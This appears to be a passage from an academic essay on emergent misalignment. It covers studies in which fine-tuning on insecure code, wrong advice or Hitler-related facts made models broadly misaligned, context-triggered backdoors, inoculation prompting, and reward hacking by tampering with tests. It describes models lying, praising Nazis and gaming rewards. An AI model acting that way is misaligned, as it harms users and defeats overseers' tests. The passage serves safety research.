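Models can also pick up habits that are much harder to spot in the data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and that came without a warning. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*, and a version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks. (Another language model usually grades the answers in these experiments.)

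In each training example, the model is writing insecure code, harming the person it is supposed to help, and writing what a malicious assistant would write. These are co-rewarded features in the sense used earlier, except that the model is imitating answers and there is no reward. A record of the fine-tuning data doesn't show which of these descriptions will also fit the model's behaviour elsewhere.

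Training on data other than insecure code can also produce the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes similar results from training on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Tan and colleagues produced some misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Those answers were harmless, so an engineer checking the data for bad conduct would have found none.

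Another paper by Betley and others, *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), describes training GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. The 90 questions all requested a distinctive answer format. Dubiński and colleagues report that the trained model behaved normally unless a question requested that format. When one did, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name, and it gave misaligned answers on other subjects. Many people like Wagner, so the model needed pretraining to connect the 90 facts to Hitler, and to connect Hitler to cruelty.

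### Narrow and general solutions

A model could fit the insecure-code data by learning to write insecure code and changing nothing else. Anna Soligo and colleagues compared narrow solutions of this kind with the general solution, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution was much easier to reach on measures of efficiency and stability. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the general solution also consistently achieved a lower loss on the narrow data. If so, the general solution fit that data better, and the training signal itself favoured it.

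The earlier toy model suggests how this could happen. Its features had scales of 1 and 3, so a network could predict the reward with a weight of 1 on the weaker feature alone or 1/3 on the stronger feature alone. If pretraining has left a model with a strong feature for malicious speakers, a small change in how it uses that feature could produce many insecure answers. Learning the same answers as a special rule about Python might take a larger change.

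Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They wanted pairs of runs in which one run learned the financial data at least as well as the other but behaved better elsewhere. The largest such difference in behavior shrank as they tested on more questions, so they found no clear case. A narrow solution may still exist, since they varied only the schedule and used one model and one dataset.

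They also tried to predict which questions would bring out misalignment. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its activations on each test question, and these accounted for 20–50% of the variation in its later scores. But different fine-tuning datasets led to different patterns of misalignment, so the model's state before fine-tuning can't fully explain its behaviour afterwards.

### Training data that separate the contexts

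Adding a coin in the middle of a level gave the CoinRun agents evidence about which feature earned the reward. Developers can similarly mix bad examples with good ones, which shows the model that bad answers belong only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the model learns to give bad answers only in those contexts.

In one test, models were trained on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. In others, they were trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, or on the code first and the conversations afterwards. Another dataset contained conversations in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. In each case, the models were asked general questions with and without a cue that recalled the bad examples.

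| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to be a Python string |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | 0.41% when the answer had to be a Python string |
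| Insecure code that users requested for a legitimate purpose (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% when the prompt mentioned preparing a class |

Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern *conditional misalignment*. They suggest that fine-tuning both changes a model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that good examples mostly undo the general change. The pattern also makes clean test results less reassuring. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models trained on an even mix of harmful advice and ordinary chat showed significant misalignment (18%), but the other five may still have been misaligned in contexts that resembled the harmful advice.

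The training history was useful here because the experimenters could tell from it which cues to try. Someone who knew that the poison was always in the fish could guess that a question about a fishing trip was worth asking, but could not predict the model's answer from the recipes alone. The cue brought back misconduct on many subjects, not just bad recipes, and to expect this an engineer would have to know what the model associates with poisoning people.

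The order of the training data seems to have mattered more here than in the mazes studied by Brown and Young. Under the coding cue, more than 20% of answers were misaligned when the insecure code was mixed with good conversations, compared with less than 0.5% when all the good conversations came last. The comparison is rough because the amounts of data were not matched.

### The same answers under a different instruction

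Most of these experiments changed the answers that the model learned from, or their order. Only the experiment in which users asked for insecure code kept the original answers and changed the requests instead. *Inoculation prompting* also changes only the requests. The experimenter adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes the model on the same answers, and removes the instruction for testing.

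Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers in capitalized Spanish and added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt. When tested without that instruction, the model almost always answered new questions in English, but often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, and was also removed for the test, the model answered in Spanish with normal letters. So the same answers taught the model one habit or the other, depending on a single sentence in the training prompts.

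Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training similarly prevented most of the broad misalignment caused by data showing insecure code, cheating on tests or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviours in the data.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the same idea. In one experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data and low ratings in the test data. A model told during training that such reviews had higher ratings relied on ambiance much less in the test than a model that wasn't told. In another experiment, a model was trained on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its expected answer. When the training prompts asked for a program that would work only on that test, the model later wrote more correct programs than it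 did after ordinary fine-tuning.

A small calculation shows how one instruction can do so much. Let the probability that a model answers in Spanish be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a score to which the model's features contribute. Suppose z starts at −4.6, so the model answers in Spanish 1% of the time, and training continues until it does so 99% of the time, which requires z = 4.6. Without an instruction, a feature that is active in every conversation must supply the whole increase of 9.2, so the model ends up speaking Spanish everywhere.

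Now suppose that the instruction to speak Spanish already raises z to 2.2 before training, which makes Spanish 90% likely. Training then has to add only 2.4. If one feature is always active and another is active to the same degree but only when the instruction is present, each supplies 1.2. Without the instruction, z is −4.6 + 1.2 = −3.4, so the model speaks Spanish about 3% of the time.

An irrelevant instruction would leave the starting z at −4.6. Training would again have to add 9.2, half from each feature, so without the instruction z would then be 0, a 50% chance of Spanish. In this example, the presence of any instruction lowers the final rate from 99% to 50%, and the instruction's meaning lowers it further to 3%.

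*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the second effect as explaining away. For an answer y to a prompt x, it measures the effect of an instruction as

log π(y | x, with the instruction) − log π(y | x, without it)

where π is the model before fine-tuning. In the example this is log 0.9 − log 0.01, or about 4.5, for the instruction to speak Spanish, and 0 for the irrelevant one. The larger the number, the less fine-tuning has to change the model to make the answer likely.

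### Two explanations of inoculation

An etiological theorist can say that the instruction changed the training history. In the ordinary data, the model saw Spanish responses to every kind of request, whereas in the inoculated data it saw them in response to requests for Spanish. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly describes the model as learning a different association between prompts and behaviour. On this view, the earlier mistake was to describe the history by its outputs alone, and we can predict the result from the history once we include the instructions.

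How well a training-only instruction works also depends on what it says. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that closely resembled one of their effective instructions but didn't mention errors in the code, and it failed to prevent the misalignment. Unrelated instructions also did much worse in experiments by Wichers and colleagues. So the instruction's meaning has to make the bad answers less surprising to the model, and the model learned that meaning in earlier training.

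Two experiments changed an instruction's meaning while keeping its wording fixed. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to write in capitals when its prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish text in all capitals, using one prompt or the other. "You are Bob" held back the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and Tan and colleagues don't explain why.

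O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did something similar with an invented token. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents in which AI systems misbehave in a context marked by the token and behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice, with a prompt saying that the model was in that context. When they tested it without the token, it gave misaligned answers on other subjects at a rate of 0.17, compared with 0.41 for a matching model that had not seen the documents. Using the same prompt without the documents did not help. But the method didn't carry over robustly to a smaller and a larger model, and prompts similar to the training prompts brought some of the misalignment back.

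These experiments suggest that the pretrained model's associations are the better predictor, but earlier training produced those associations too. O'Brien and colleagues created one by choosing the training documents. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced others to their likely sources. They found internal features that fine-tuning on bad examples had strengthened. Amplifying single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents from pretraining data for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

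A complete history would therefore include the associations, and the two explanations don't conflict. The calculation connects them, since the size of each update depends on the probability the model already assigned to the answer. But nobody can work out what a model will associate with poisoned fish by reading its pretraining data, and measuring the associations in the model is much easier.

Wichers and colleagues recorded how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the bad behaviour before fine-tuning. This correlated with how well the instruction prevented the behaviour afterwards, at 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth setting, it couldn't predict which instructions would work, because none of them had any effect on the model before fine-tuning, although some still worked as inoculations. Small differences in wording also mattered in ways that are hard to explain.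 "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

### When the behaviour comes back

In the calculation, some of the learning becomes tied to the instruction, so the model should misbehave when it is given the instruction again, and models often do. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting models claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time when given the instruction and almost never without it. Models that had not been inoculated did so 31% of the time.

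The same models also claimed to be Hitler at substantial rates under the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Their training history might explain this, since that instruction shares most of its words with the one used in training. Shared wording doesn't readily explain a result from Tan and colleagues, who found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model inoculated with the sentence about a malicious, evil assistant. Chance also matters. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some training runs produced models that never claimed to be Hitler, and others produced models that did so up to 90% of the time. Knowing the training procedure was therefore not enough to predict the result of a single run, as was also true of the agents that learned to find a yellow line.

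Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared a model's activations just before it began to answer with its activations under the inoculation prompt in training. In the smaller of two models, the similarity between these activations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how much misalignment a prompt brought back, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. In the larger model the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. For capital letters the difference was greater, with a correlation of at least 0.90 for the activations and a slightly negative one for the texts. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer that gave the highest correlation, which may make the method look better than it is, and they didn't intervene to test whether the similarity causes the behaviour.

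### Reward hacking

Most of these experiments trained models to imitate answers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic instead studied models trained with real rewards. *Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as by tampering with the tests that check a program. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom, models in MacDiarmid's study that discovered such hacks while training on coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated situations.

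Dubiński and colleagues report that when MacDiarmid's team trained the model further on chat-like prompts, the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model had to carry out tasks. They also report that inoculating the model during reinforcement learning, with a prompt that made hacking acceptable, reduced the misalignment by 75–90%. Rewriting the prompts afterwards and training a model to imitate the episodes did not prevent the misalignment.

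Here the program rewarded passing the tests, both with and without the instruction. A theory that bases content on what the reward depended on, as Millikan's does, should therefore give both models the same goal, yet one misbehaved far more than the other. An etiological theorist could reasonably reply that training reinforced different things, because hacking meant breaking the rules in one case and following them in the other. But this reply works only if the model already treats hacking as a kind of rule-breaking. MacDiarmid's team gives a similar explanation, that the instruction interrupts a link between hacking and misalignment that the model learned in pretraining.

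Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute partly reproduced the misalignment outside Anthropic's systems. In a discussion of the work, they agreed that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from their inoculation experiments. Evidence for the size of the effect under reinforcement learning therefore comes mainly from Anthropic's own study.

### What researchers predicted in advance

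*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) mentions a pre-publication survey of experts which showed that emergent misalignment was highly unexpected. Those experts knew what the fine-tuning data contained and roughly how pretraining works, so general knowledge of the training history wasn't enough to predict the result.

Later predictions were less ambitious but did better. Wichers and colleagues proposed that instructions which bring out a behaviour would also inoculate against it, and the correlations mostly support this. Tan and colleagues designed the Alice and Bob experiment to test their explanation, and half of it worked as expected. Dubiński and colleagues created the fish recipes to test whether safe examples would prevent misalignment. They also considered whether inoculation would avoid leaving a hidden trigger if the model trained on answers it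 had written itself under the instruction. A trigger remained, and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the instruction returned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

All these predictions concern whether a known kind of misconduct will become more or less common. None is a prediction, from the training record alone, of what new kind of conduct will appear, which is what the experts failed to foresee. For a language model, researchers have no ready-made list of features like Brown and Young's colours and shapes.

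### Desires or dispositions

Most of the evidence is models' answers to questions. A model that praises Nazis when asked about history is disposed to say terrible things, but it need not be trying to achieve anything. On Butlin's account, training a model to imitate example answers can't give it goals. If so, the insecure-code and Hitler models changed a great deal without acquiring any new goals.

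The reward-hacking models are better candidates for having desires, since they learned from the consequences of their actions and some of their misconduct occurred in tasks with several steps. To show that such a model had a desire, an experimenter would want to see it reach the same result by other means when the usual means failed. An average rate of misaligned behaviour across many tests doesn't show this. The features that Vetter and colleagues strengthened and weakened control a wide range of conduct, but a feature for playing a villain could too, and saying what the feature represents raises the same regress as before.

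The etiological theories don't fit the broad misconduct well either. Fine-tuning strengthened whatever made insecure code more likely, so the function of the strengthened features in that training was to produce insecure code. Praise for Nazis never helped the model match a training answer, so it is a side effect, like the thumping of a heart. If we look back to pretraining, the same features may have had the function of predicting what villains say, which would make the model's behaviour less surprising. But our reason for looking there is that we have already seen how the model behaves.
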